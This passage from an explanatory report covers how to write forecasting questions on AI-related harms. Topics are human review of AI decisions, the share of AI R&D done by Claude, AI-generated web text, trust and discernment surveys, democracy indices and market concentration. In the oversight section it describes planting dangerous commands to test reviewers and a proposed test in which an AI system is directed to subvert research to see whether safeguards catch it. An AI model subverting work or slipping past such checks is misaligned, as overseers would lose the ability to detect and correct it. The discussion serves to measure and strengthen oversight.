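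These estimates are rough, because catching 10 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 11% to 33%, or between 60 and 180 real errors. The calculation also assumes that every override was justified. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, the error rate e satisfies 0.02 = 0.2e + 0.01(1 − e), which gives about 53 real errors instead of 100. The agency can estimate the rate of wrong overrides by also including decisions it knows are correct.

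Anthropic ran a test of this kind before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share who caught it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, such a low catch rate makes the 97% approval rate look much less reassuring.

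With this test, it is also unclear whether oversight declines when people hand review to software that catches more errors. If oversight means stopping mistakes, it improves. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate, because the people in charge would otherwise have no independent way to notice when it fails. An organizer can ask separate questions about how many planted errors the whole process catches and how many of them people catch unaided.

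Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who suspect a test will also concentrate harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for AI companies, including a related test in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its research and checks whether the usual safeguards detect the attempt.

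### Will human-review laws produce data?

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Mondaq (2026), the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision.

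That notice goes to the worker, and Mondaq's summary mentions no requirement that employers report totals to the state. California's new layoff law requires employers to send their notices to a state agency as well as to the workers. Without a similar requirement, nobody outside a company could easily count its automated firings.

The notices would be a poor measure of human oversight even if the state published them all. Employers must state in each one that a person corroborated the decision, so the human review rate would be 100% among employers that obey the law.

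A question could resolve on the number of citations the state's Labor Commissioner issues under the law. But a low number could mean that employers comply, that workers don't complain, or that the commissioner has too few inspectors. Court cases may provide more information, because an employer has to prove that it complied and will want to keep records of its reviews, but they would be a small and unrepresentative sample. The most useful addition to the law would be a requirement that each employer report every year how many automated recommendations its reviewers considered, how many they rejected, and how they did on a test of whether they catch planted errors.

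### Two questions and how to game them

Until then, the evidence on AI R&D consists of "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The first question below relies on one of those releases.

> Will Anthropic report that Claude led or performed alone at least 60% of its AI R&D work in December 2027? Administrators use the first figure Anthropic publishes for that month by June 30, 2028. If Anthropic has changed its rating model or method, administrators annul the question unless Anthropic has also rated August 2026 again in the new way and got a result within five percentage points of 26%.

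"Or performed alone" matters because the share at AL4 would fall if work moved up to AL5.

The second question relies on comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues propose but no company has yet tried. Outside auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain its design and results without help from AI, much as in a thesis defense. The team passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member can answer the auditors' questions. Nobody has to explain why the model itself behaves as it does.

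> Will teams at Anthropic fail at least 25% of the comprehension audits that outside auditors conduct there in 2028? The auditors must choose at least 40 pieces of work at random and publish the results by June 30, 2029. An audit counts as a failure if the team does not attend in the time allowed. If there are fewer than 40 audits, administrators annul the question.

Anthropic controls almost everything about the first figure, including what counts as a task and which records the raters see. It could lower the share by adding a human check halfway through each task, or raise it by leaving out areas where people still do most of the work. It might be tempted to do either, since a high figure could impress investors and a low one could reassure regulators. Outside reviewers can expose weak evidence, but only after publication. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February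 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

A metric can also miss the harm without anyone manipulating it. He et al. looked for signs that developers were splitting up their work to reach the doubling target and found that pull requests had instead become larger. The metric rose without manipulation, but it did not capture the decline in human review.

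Staff could game the audit by cramming beforehand or feeding the questions to an AI system during the meeting, and managers could send whoever explains things best. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, follow-up questions, and the right to summon anyone who had a material role. The auditors may be a bigger weakness, because they could go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Bodkin and colleagues note that this commitment does not include testing what staff understand.

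Chance affects the audit question too. If 15% of the work would fail an audit, a random sample of 40 would still reach the 25% threshold about 7% of the time. Finding a single failure can take fewer audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but 90 are needed for the same chance if only 5% would.

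The simplest way for a company to get either question annulled is to stop publishing the figure or refuse the auditors. It is more likely to do that when the results are bad, so forecasters would mostly be scored on cases where oversight had held up. Each question therefore needs a companion question on whether the figure or audit report will appear by the deadline, which resolves no if it does not.

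## Measuring damage to public knowledge

Researchers can study public knowledge without a company's cooperation by downloading web pages and surveying the public. Their figures measure three separate things that news coverage often conflates: how much content AI makes, how much people trust what they read, and how well people tell true claims from false ones. The last is closest to the harm but has the least data. AI could write half the web without misleading anyone, and people could lose trust in the news without getting worse at judging individual claims.

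### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers estimate AI's share of the web by running a detector over a sample of pages. A detector is software that looks for patterns more common in AI text than in human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. So did *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a firm that helps companies attract search traffic. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive instead. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covered 1,500 local and national newspapers.

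| Source | Sample | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% of all pages and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
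| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% of new articles mostly AI-written in early 2026 |
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | 186,000 newspaper articles, June to September 2025 | Pangram | 9% partly or fully AI-written |

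Much of the variation among estimates comes from counting different things. Many web pages predate widespread AI writing, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones. Their trends can also differ. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that its share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. Both can be right, because AI's share of all pages keeps rising as long as its share of new pages is higher.

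The 10% and 33% figures for English pages are harder to reconcile because both studies used the same archive and the same open detector, one month apart. The question "Did more than 20% of English web pages contain AI text in summer 2026?" would resolve no under the first figure and yes under the second.

There is less data on AI-generated text in Wikipedia and scientific papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an analysis using GPTZero that suggested AI may have generated over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of open-access medical papers by March 2025.

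Researchers can estimate AI use without detectors by counting the papers that declare it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) finds such declarations in 0.53% of 2023 papers and 3.61% of 2025 papers on medRxiv, a site for medical research that has not yet been peer reviewed. But this method misses undisclosed use, and only 7 of 200 newspaper articles flagged for AI use disclosed any.

In 2022, the EU police agency Europol reported an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). None of the measured shares comes near 90%, but the forecast can't be resolved cleanly because "online content" could include videos and social media posts, which these studies leave out.

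### Correcting for detector error

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share of a sample combines correct flags on AI texts with false alarms on human ones. If both error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true share:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

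Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 50% of pages, the true share is 0.45 / 0.85, or 53%. If it flags 10%, the true share is 0.05 / 0.85, or 6%, because nearly half the flags are false alarms.

When AI text is rare, small errors in the assumed specificity change the estimate a lot. If specificity were 0.91 instead of 0.95, a flagged share of 10% would imply a true share of about 1%, while a flagged share of 50% would imply about 51%. When AI text is common, sensitivity matters more. With specificity at 0.95, lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the estimate for a 50% flagged share from 53% to 69%.

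The medical papers show how large the correction can be. Before generative AI was popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of papers in a month. It flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors declared using AI. Correcting the 11.2% for those error rates gives (0.112 − 0.022) / (0.40 − 0.022), or about 24%. This is a rough estimate of the share of papers with any AI help, including light editing that a detector might reasonably not flag.

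*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies the same formula to computer science preprints, using papers from before ChatGPT to estimate false alarms. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate statistical model because error rates vary by type of page. They set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language.

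Sensitivity can look too high if researchers test a detector on texts like those it was trained on. When Visokay and colleagues dropped such texts, the measured sensitivity for English fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For other languages it was 0.36.

Detector error alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 10% and 33%. Correcting Bestvater and colleagues' 10% for a sensitivity of 0.73 and the 1% false alarm rate that the Pew Research Center found on old pages raises it to about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, their setup would have to catch only 28% of the AI pages. Other differences in method probably matter too. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with under 500 characters of main text, and the two teams set different cut-offs for what the detector flags.

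### Why detectors age

Developers train detectors on the output of particular models, and people then switch to newer models. Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity partly on text from 2023 models. Their model allows sensitivity to have changed since then, but they acknowledge that they can distinguish such a change from a real change in AI's share only by assumption. If text from newer models became harder to detect, the flagged share could fall even as the amount of AI text grew. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors, a result cited in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

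Updating the detector creates a different problem because it can change the estimates. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, relied on one detector. When Graphite switched to an average of three, its estimates of the AI share fell by 3.3 percentage points on average, and the estimated numbers of AI and human articles became about equal. A newer detector also isn't necessarily better on old text. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 did not detect the output of two of OpenAI's oldest models.

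A question about AI's share of the web should specify the archive, the languages, the minimum length, whether it covers all pages or only new ones, and whether AI-edited text counts. It should also fix the detector's version and cut-off. The organizers should save a copy of the detector, which is possible with an open one but not with a commercial service. Near the deadline, they should measure its error rates again on text from the models then in use. If they have to change detectors, they should rescore the baseline pages with the new one.

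### More AI text does not have to mean more errors

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. Paid fact-checkers judged claims from each month's sample, and the share of false claims did not rise significantly with the share of AI text (a correlation of −0.19). Most of the US adults they surveyed believed that false claims had risen with AI text. The test was weak, since 33 months of data are compatible with correlations from about −0.5 to +0.15, but it does not support using the share of AI text as a measure of error.

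They did find that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, and much more positive in tone. A narrower range of ideas could damage public knowledge even if it added no false claims.

People also read some pages more than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most linked sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT results, though the firm sells search advice. A question about the most linked sites would better reflect what people see.

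### What trust surveys measure

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Trust in news was 37%, the lowest level since the series began in 2015, according to the data journalism site iMEdD Lab. It fell by five points or more in 19 markets, and by ten in the Philippines.

Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* covers only Americans but goes back to the 1970s. In 2025, 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, down from 31% a year earlier. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* gives the margin of error as four points, so the three-point drop could be chance. It also quotes the question, which asks about the mass media "such as newspapers, TV and radio". Those examples leave out websites and chatbots, where much AI text appears.

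Pew has asked Americans how much they trust the information they get from national news organizations, while Edelman, a public relations firm, has asked people in more than two dozen countries whether they trust the media to do what is right. Someone can trust a newspaper's facts but distrust its motives, so the two surveys can get different results without contradicting each other. A forecasting question therefore has to name one survey and one wording.

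None of these surveys can isolate the effect of AI. The trust measured by Gallup's poll had already fallen from around 70% in the 1970s to 40% by 2020, which is about 30 of the 42 points it has lost. Politics can also move trust quickly. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. The White House changed parties in between, and AP-NORC links the drop in trust in government information to shifts along party lines. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that trust in federal agencies fell by seven points in the same survey, more than trust in any of the other 14 sources.

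Even a fall in trust caused by AI would be hard to interpret. If the share of accurate articles dropped from 90% to 70%, readers would be right to trust them less. Dolezal and colleagues worry instead that people might stop believing anything, including what is true. Rising trust could be worse than either if it came from AI text that sounds authoritative and is often wrong. As a small-scale example, Claude users rated potentially distorting conversations unusually favorably.

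### Testing whether people can tell true from false

In a test of discernment, people see a mix of true and false claims and say which they believe. The simplest score is the share of true claims they accept minus the share of false claims they accept. The table compares an invented baseline with three ways it could change.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | All claims accepted | Discernment |
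|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| People grow suspicious of everything | 50% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |
| People doubt more of what is true | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20 points |
| People believe almost anything | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |

On a trust survey, the last row would probably look like good news and the second row would look the worst. A survey with only false claims would show an improvement in the second row and no change in the third. A survey needs both true and false claims to show that discernment halved in the last two rows.

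The result also depends on the scoring formula. Psychologists often use a score called d′, which converts each share to a position on a normal curve before subtracting. The baseline has a d′ of 1.05 and the suspicious public has 1.28, so by this measure general suspicion would count as an improvement. Question writers have to specify in the criteria which score decides the question.

Most experiments of this kind run once, using headlines from that time, so they can't show a trend. The closest to a regular series is the *Reality Gap Index* from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Each month, the polling firm YouGov asks a representative sample of Americans about three widely shared false claims, and the index is the share who believe at least one.

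The index would be a poor resolution source for a question about discernment because it includes no true claims. The "at least one" rule also inflates the figure. If 20% of people believed each of the three claims, the index would be 49% if the beliefs were independent, but 20% if the same people believed all three.

The result also depends on which claims are spreading each month. The index peaked at 64% in July and August 2025, when two especially viral claims dominated the news, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*. One was that President Trump had declared martial law in Washington. NewsGuard calls the index the first ongoing measure of its kind in the country. It launched in 2025, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT.

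Asking people to rate their own ability can't replace testing it. In the AP-NORC survey, 37% of Americans said it was hard to know whether the information they came across about election candidates was true, but the other 63% could include many who are confident and wrong.

### A question of each type

> **AI-made content.** Will at least 60% of English-only pages in the first Common Crawl snapshot of 2029 contain AI-generated or AI-edited text? Administrators resolve the question using an estimate that follows Visokay and colleagues' published method, with error rates remeasured on text from models released in 2028. If nobody publishes such an estimate by the end of 2029, they annul the question.

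> **Trust.** Will average trust in news be below 34% in the Reuters Institute's 2029 report? The average includes only markets that the Institute surveyed in both 2026 and 2029. Administrators annul this forecasting question if the Institute changes the wording of its survey question on trust.

> **Discernment.** Will Americans' discernment be at least five points lower in September 2030 than in September 2027? Organizers commission the same survey in both months, with at least 2,000 adults and checks against fake respondents. Each adult judges ten true and ten false claims without looking anything up. These come from a pool of 100 claims of each kind, drawn at random from those that three named fact-checking groups rated in the previous six months. If either survey doesn't take place, administrators annul the question.

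The content question is the easiest to forecast. AI's share of English-only pages has been growing by about 10.8 points a year, which would take it from 33% in August 2026 to about 59% in January 2029. The main uncertainty is whether growth will slow or detectors will stop recognizing AI text. However the question resolves, the result would not show that people know less.

The trust question costs nothing to resolve, and averaging several years would reduce the noise. But a yes could result from worse news, more careful readers, or an election that left one party's voters bitter.

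The discernment question needs 100 claims of each kind because some claims are much easier to judge than others. Suppose belief in individual claims varies with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 40 claims of each kind, random selection of claims would produce a five-point drop about 9% of the time even if discernment had not changed. With 100, that falls to about 2%.

Forecasters who care about the harm should prefer the discernment question, even though it requires paying for two surveys and won't resolve until 2030. A drop in discernment would still not prove that AI was the cause. The organizers could partly test this by letting an extra, randomly chosen group consult a chatbot during the test, which would show whether the tools people now use to check facts help or hurt their judgment. The trust question is worth asking only alongside the discernment question. If trust falls and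 discernment holds steady, people have probably become more cautious, but if both fall, they are probably rejecting true information along with false.

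## Resolving questions about concentrated power

Question writers can use long-running published ratings for questions about concentrated political power. Freedom House, a US research and advocacy group, has rated the freedom of countries every year since 1973. There is a standard formula for measuring concentrated economic power, but the data are poorer. Neither the ratings nor the formula shows whether AI caused a change.

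### How three organizations score democracy

| Publisher | Scale | Who rates | What they rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0 to 1 | Over 4,200 scholars and other experts, typically five to ten for each item in each country | Hundreds of narrow items, such as election violence |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | About 150 to 170 outside analysts and advisers, whose proposals staff review | 25 indicators, each worth 0 to 4 points |
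| Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) | 0 to 10 | Experts, with opinion polls for some answers | Questions worth 0, 0.5 or 1, in five categories |

V-Dem has the most elaborate method. Its statistical model estimates a country's true position on each item together with each expert's reliability and strictness. An expert whose ratings move in the opposite direction from her colleagues' gets less weight. If an expert regularly gives a 2 where others give a 3, the model treats her 2 as roughly equal to their 3. The result is a best estimate with a range of plausible values, which widens when experts disagree.

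V-Dem then combines the items into indices. The five components of its electoral index are suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem averages two versions of the index, one that adds the components and one that multiplies them. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on clean elections would get 0.74 from adding, 0.07 from multiplying and 0.40 on average, so good scores elsewhere only partly make up for rigged elections. The Liberal Democracy Index, which V-Dem's reports mostly use, also covers the courts, the legislature and the rule of law.

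Freedom House changes a score only for a real-world change with evidence of its effects. Gorokhovskaia writes in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that this must be an event, a series of events, or "the final culmination of a more gradual change". The rule helps keep analysts' passing moods from influencing scores, but a slow erosion of freedom may not affect the score until it is complete. A question about whether a country's score will fall by 2030 could therefore resolve no while the erosion is well under way.

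V-Dem also revises past scores, recalculating its whole dataset every year as it adds experts and improves the data. Its 2025 edition counted 29 liberal democracies, as the campaign group Democracy Without Borders reported. The 2026 edition counts 31, even though the United States lost that status in the meantime. Someone comparing these figures would conclude that the world had gained two liberal democracies, so resolvers should take the baseline and the final score from the same edition.

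### The readings for 2025

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries were close to the dividing line, so the number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95. By V-Dem's criteria, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

The question "Did democracy decline worldwide in 2025?" would resolve yes using V-Dem or Freedom House and no using the EIU. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35. But the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) is subtitled "Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline". The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* reports that the EIU's global average rose from 5.17 to 5.19. Across 167 countries, that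 is a total gain of about 3.3 points, which changes in a few countries could account for.

The Pew Research Center compared the three indices' ratings of the United States, which agree. EIU (2026) reports that the country's score fell by 0.2 points and its rank fell from 28th to 34th. V-Dem's score for the country fell to its 1965 level.

Even within V-Dem's index, the size of the global decline depends on how the average weights countries.

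| Weighting | Peak of the world average | Fall from the peak by 2025 | When it was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts once | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Over 50 years ago |

The GDP-weighted version comes closest to measuring democracies' share of the world's economic power. But it would fall if China's economy grew faster than everyone else's, even if no country's system of government changed. To find out whether citizens are losing influence, it would be better to weight by population or ask about named countries.

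### Do the experts see a decline that isn't there?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng questioned whether the global decline in democracy was real. They looked at indicators that take little judgment to record. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit from 2000 to 2018, 60 seriously tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered. An average of twelve such indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

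Little and Meng offer two explanations, which could both be true. Rulers may have switched to subtler methods that these indicators miss. Or experts may have become harsher because news coverage of democratic decline has increased and standards have risen. V-Dem's model corrects for differences in strictness between experts, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time.

In their reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede that their model probably could not correct for experts who all became stricter in the same years, but they doubt that this has happened. If experts had generally become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen everywhere, yet from 2012 to 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined on the electoral index, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no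 clear change. Experts may also revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% did so, with no tendency to revise them downward. This second test is weaker than it looks, because an expert could grade new years more harshly without changing her old ratings.

Critics also object to Little and Meng's indicators of democracy. Most of the indicators set a low bar, so a country can deteriorate a great deal before its score drops, and 43% of the yearly country records lack a quarter or more of the indicators. Gorokhovskaia, of Freedom House, argues that a factual count can mislead, since killings of journalists in Russia fell from 31 before 2010 to six afterwards while independent media disappeared from the country.

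*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested more directly whether experts' pessimism affects their ratings. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, of whom 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. They rated their country at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering the global question first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants.

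This is reassuring about moods but is weak evidence about a slow, shared change in standards, because a question asked a minute earlier is a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines. The confidence interval also includes effects as large as 0.11. Most of the experiment's designers work with V-Dem, though they registered their analyses in advance.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng accept that democracy is eroding in some countries, and note that none of the replies disputes their finding on elections. Freedom House's data also show steady scores for elections but large falls for free expression and the rule of law. The remaining puzzle, which Little and Meng put to their critics, is why rulers are not staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights.

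Better methods may not settle whether democracy is declining. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues estimated expert scores from observable facts alone and interpreted the result as evidence of decline. Little and Meng point out that Weitzel and colleagues themselves call the changes tiny, and that the changes are well within the margin of error.

### Writing a threshold that survives the dispute

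In Little and Meng's formal model, the change in an expert score equals the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias. V-Dem counts a decline as substantial if the score falls by at least 0.05 over ten years and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. If democracy in a country really declines by 0.03 and experts become stricter by 0.02, the score falls by 0.05 and could meet the rule. The bias could run the other way if experts grow used to the change or come under pressure from governments. A real fall of 0.06 could then show up as 0.04, and the question would resolve no.

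A question writer can cancel a shared bias by asking about differences between countries. If every score drops by 0.02 because experts become stricter, a country that really declined by 0.03 still falls 0.03 further than a country that did not change. But such a question would miss a harm that affected every country equally, which could well happen because AI spreads so fast.

It also helps to pair the expert score with a factual question, such as whether ruling parties will lose fewer national elections in 2030–2035 than in 2020–2025. If AI helps rulers hold on to power, the number of losses should eventually fall. If the expert score falls but the number of losses doesn't, either the harm lies outside elections or the experts have changed.

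V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the executive may suit questions about concentrated power better than an overall democracy score, because it measures the subject more directly. In the United States, this index fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral parts of the overall score stayed stable.

### The survey question on AI and authoritarian states

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Along with questions on catastrophes and cybercrime, it asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU would class as authoritarian, with forecasts up to 2040. The current count is two, China and Russia.

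Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states and a 5% chance of five or more. Forecasters with higher estimates argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

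The question has a reputable source and a checkable answer, but its cut-off could miss a severe decline. The EIU classes a country as authoritarian only when its score is below 4. On Metaculus, 94 forecasters collectively predicted a US score of 7.33 for 2026. If the score then dropped 0.2 points every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 4 in about 2043, so the count for 2040 would not include the United States despite years of decline.

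Scores can also fall quickly. In October 2020 a Metaculus user asked, *What will the democracy index of Kyrgyzstan be in 2022?* (nagolinc, 2020). The community forecast was 4.37 and the result was 3.62, on the other side of the category cut-off. A yes/no question about the category would not have shown how large the error was.

The Institute interprets a total of four to mean that two of today's eight large democracies have turned authoritarian, but that follows only if the list of ten countries stays the same. The total would also rise if an authoritarian country replaced a democracy in the top ten by GDP, and the ranking depends on whether economists convert GDP at market exchange rates or adjust it for local prices. The total could stay at two after a democracy collapsed, if the EIU had moved Russia out of the authoritarian category by then. Another Metaculus question has a median date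 of September 2042 for that move, with a range from 2034 to 2054.

As with Metaculus' conditional forecasts about jobs, the gap between the two forecasts is an imperfect measure of AI's effect because the forecast without assumptions already includes some chance of rapid progress. The Institute can also score the conditional forecasts only if somebody decides in 2030 that progress was rapid.

### Measuring concentration in a market

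Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Four firms with 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of a market score 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 225 = 2,850. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 3.5 in this case.

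The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the index to screen mergers. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which they kept after the change of administration in 2025, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800 points. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so merging the two smallest firms in the example would raise it by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 points.

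A forecasting question about market concentration should state a threshold in points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and leave out the label "highly concentrated," because the label's definition can change. The 2010 US merger guidelines applied it to markets above 2,500 points, and the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800. A market at 2,000 points therefore became "highly concentrated" in 2023 without any change in its firms.

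The definition of the market matters even more. If the same market is defined twice as broadly, and ten firms with 5% each make up the new half, the original four firms' shares fall to 20%, 12.5%, 10% and 7.5%. Those four contribute 712.5 points and the other ten add 250, for a total of 962.5, the equivalent of about ten equal firms. The broader definition moves the market from highly concentrated to far below that threshold, although the four companies' sales have not changed.

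### Applying the index to AI

A rough calculation is enough to show that the market for AI **chips** is highly concentrated. Nvidia has sold well over half of the world's AI chips by value in recent years, and a firm with half a market adds 2,500 points to the index by itself. The index must therefore be above the 1,800 line, whatever the other shares are. How far above depends partly on the definition of the market. For example, a count of chip sales leaves out the chips that Google designs and uses in its own data centers.

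Questions about the market shares of **AI models** are harder to resolve, because no statistical agency publishes those shares and the large developers don't report comparable sales. Shares of revenue, users and text generated would also differ. For example, a free model that millions of people run on their own computers has many users but no revenue. The question writer has to name the unit and the publisher of the estimates, and should check whether the publisher has invested in one of the firms.

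The measured concentration of **computing power** depends on whether it is counted by owner or by user. If four cloud companies each own a quarter of all AI computing power, the concentration index is 2,500. Suppose they rent half of it in equal parts to two AI developers. Counted by user, the cloud companies have 12.5% each and the developers 25% each, so the index is 1,875. Both counts are valid, but the count by user doesn't reflect the owners' power to cut off the renters. Real companies are also tied together by investment, as Microsoft is to OpenAI, so the index also depends on whether the criteria count such partners as one firm.

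An index for a single market can miss concentrated power in two further ways. If ten developers with equal market shares all depended on one chipmaker, the market for models would score 1,000 and look competitive, while the market for chips would score 10,000. The index also doesn't measure the size of the market. If the four firms in the first example sold products worth 1% of GDP in 2026 and 20% in 2036, with the same market shares, the index would be 2,850 in both years. Someone worried about the firms' influence over society should also ask about their combined revenue as a share of GDP.

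### Tying the change to AI

A coup can lower a democracy score and an ordinary merger can raise the HHI, so the resolution criteria for a question about AI need to specify how to treat the cause of a change. They can ignore the cause, rely on a panel to judge it, or compare countries that use AI to different degrees.

> **Ignoring the cause.** Will more than 30 countries score at least 0.05 lower on V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the executive in 2035 than in 2025, with no overlap between the two years' uncertainty ranges? Administrators take both years' scores from the first edition that covers 2035, and annul the question if V-Dem has not published one by the end of 2037.

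> **Asking a panel.** Will at least five of nine judges conclude that, in three or more of those countries, the decline would not have happened without the government's use of AI?

> **Comparing countries.** Will that index fall by at least 0.03 more, on average, from 2025 to 2035 in the 30 countries whose governments used AI most for surveillance in 2025 than in the 30 that used it least? Administrators use a list of both groups that the organizers publish before forecasting opens. Before applying the 0.03 threshold, they subtract the difference between the two groups' average falls from 2015 to 2025.

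The first takes the least work to resolve and has a useful baseline. From 2015 to 2025, legislative constraints declined by this standard in 21 countries and improved in four, mostly before generative AI was of much use to governments. A result of 22 in 2035 would therefore be unremarkable. A result of 45 would show that something had changed, but it wouldn't be enough to identify what.

The panel's question is closest to what people want to know, but it is hard to judge because governments could often have used police informers instead of AI, and they have reason to hide the evidence. Judges could find that AI was one of several tools in nearly every country but be unable to prove that it was decisive in any of them, and the question would then resolve no.

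The comparison needs no such judgments, but governments that already intend to restrict their opponents are the most likely to buy surveillance tools, so the criteria subtract the gap between the groups' declines in the previous decade. If the index fell by 0.08 in the first group and 0.03 in the second from 2025 to 2035, the raw gap would be 0.05. If the gap had been 0.04 in the previous decade, only 0.01 would be left and the question would resolve no. Subtraction does not correct for this bias if a government buys the tools because it has only just decided to crack down. The comparison also understates the harm if AI-made propaganda from one country affects elections in another, because the second group would decline too.

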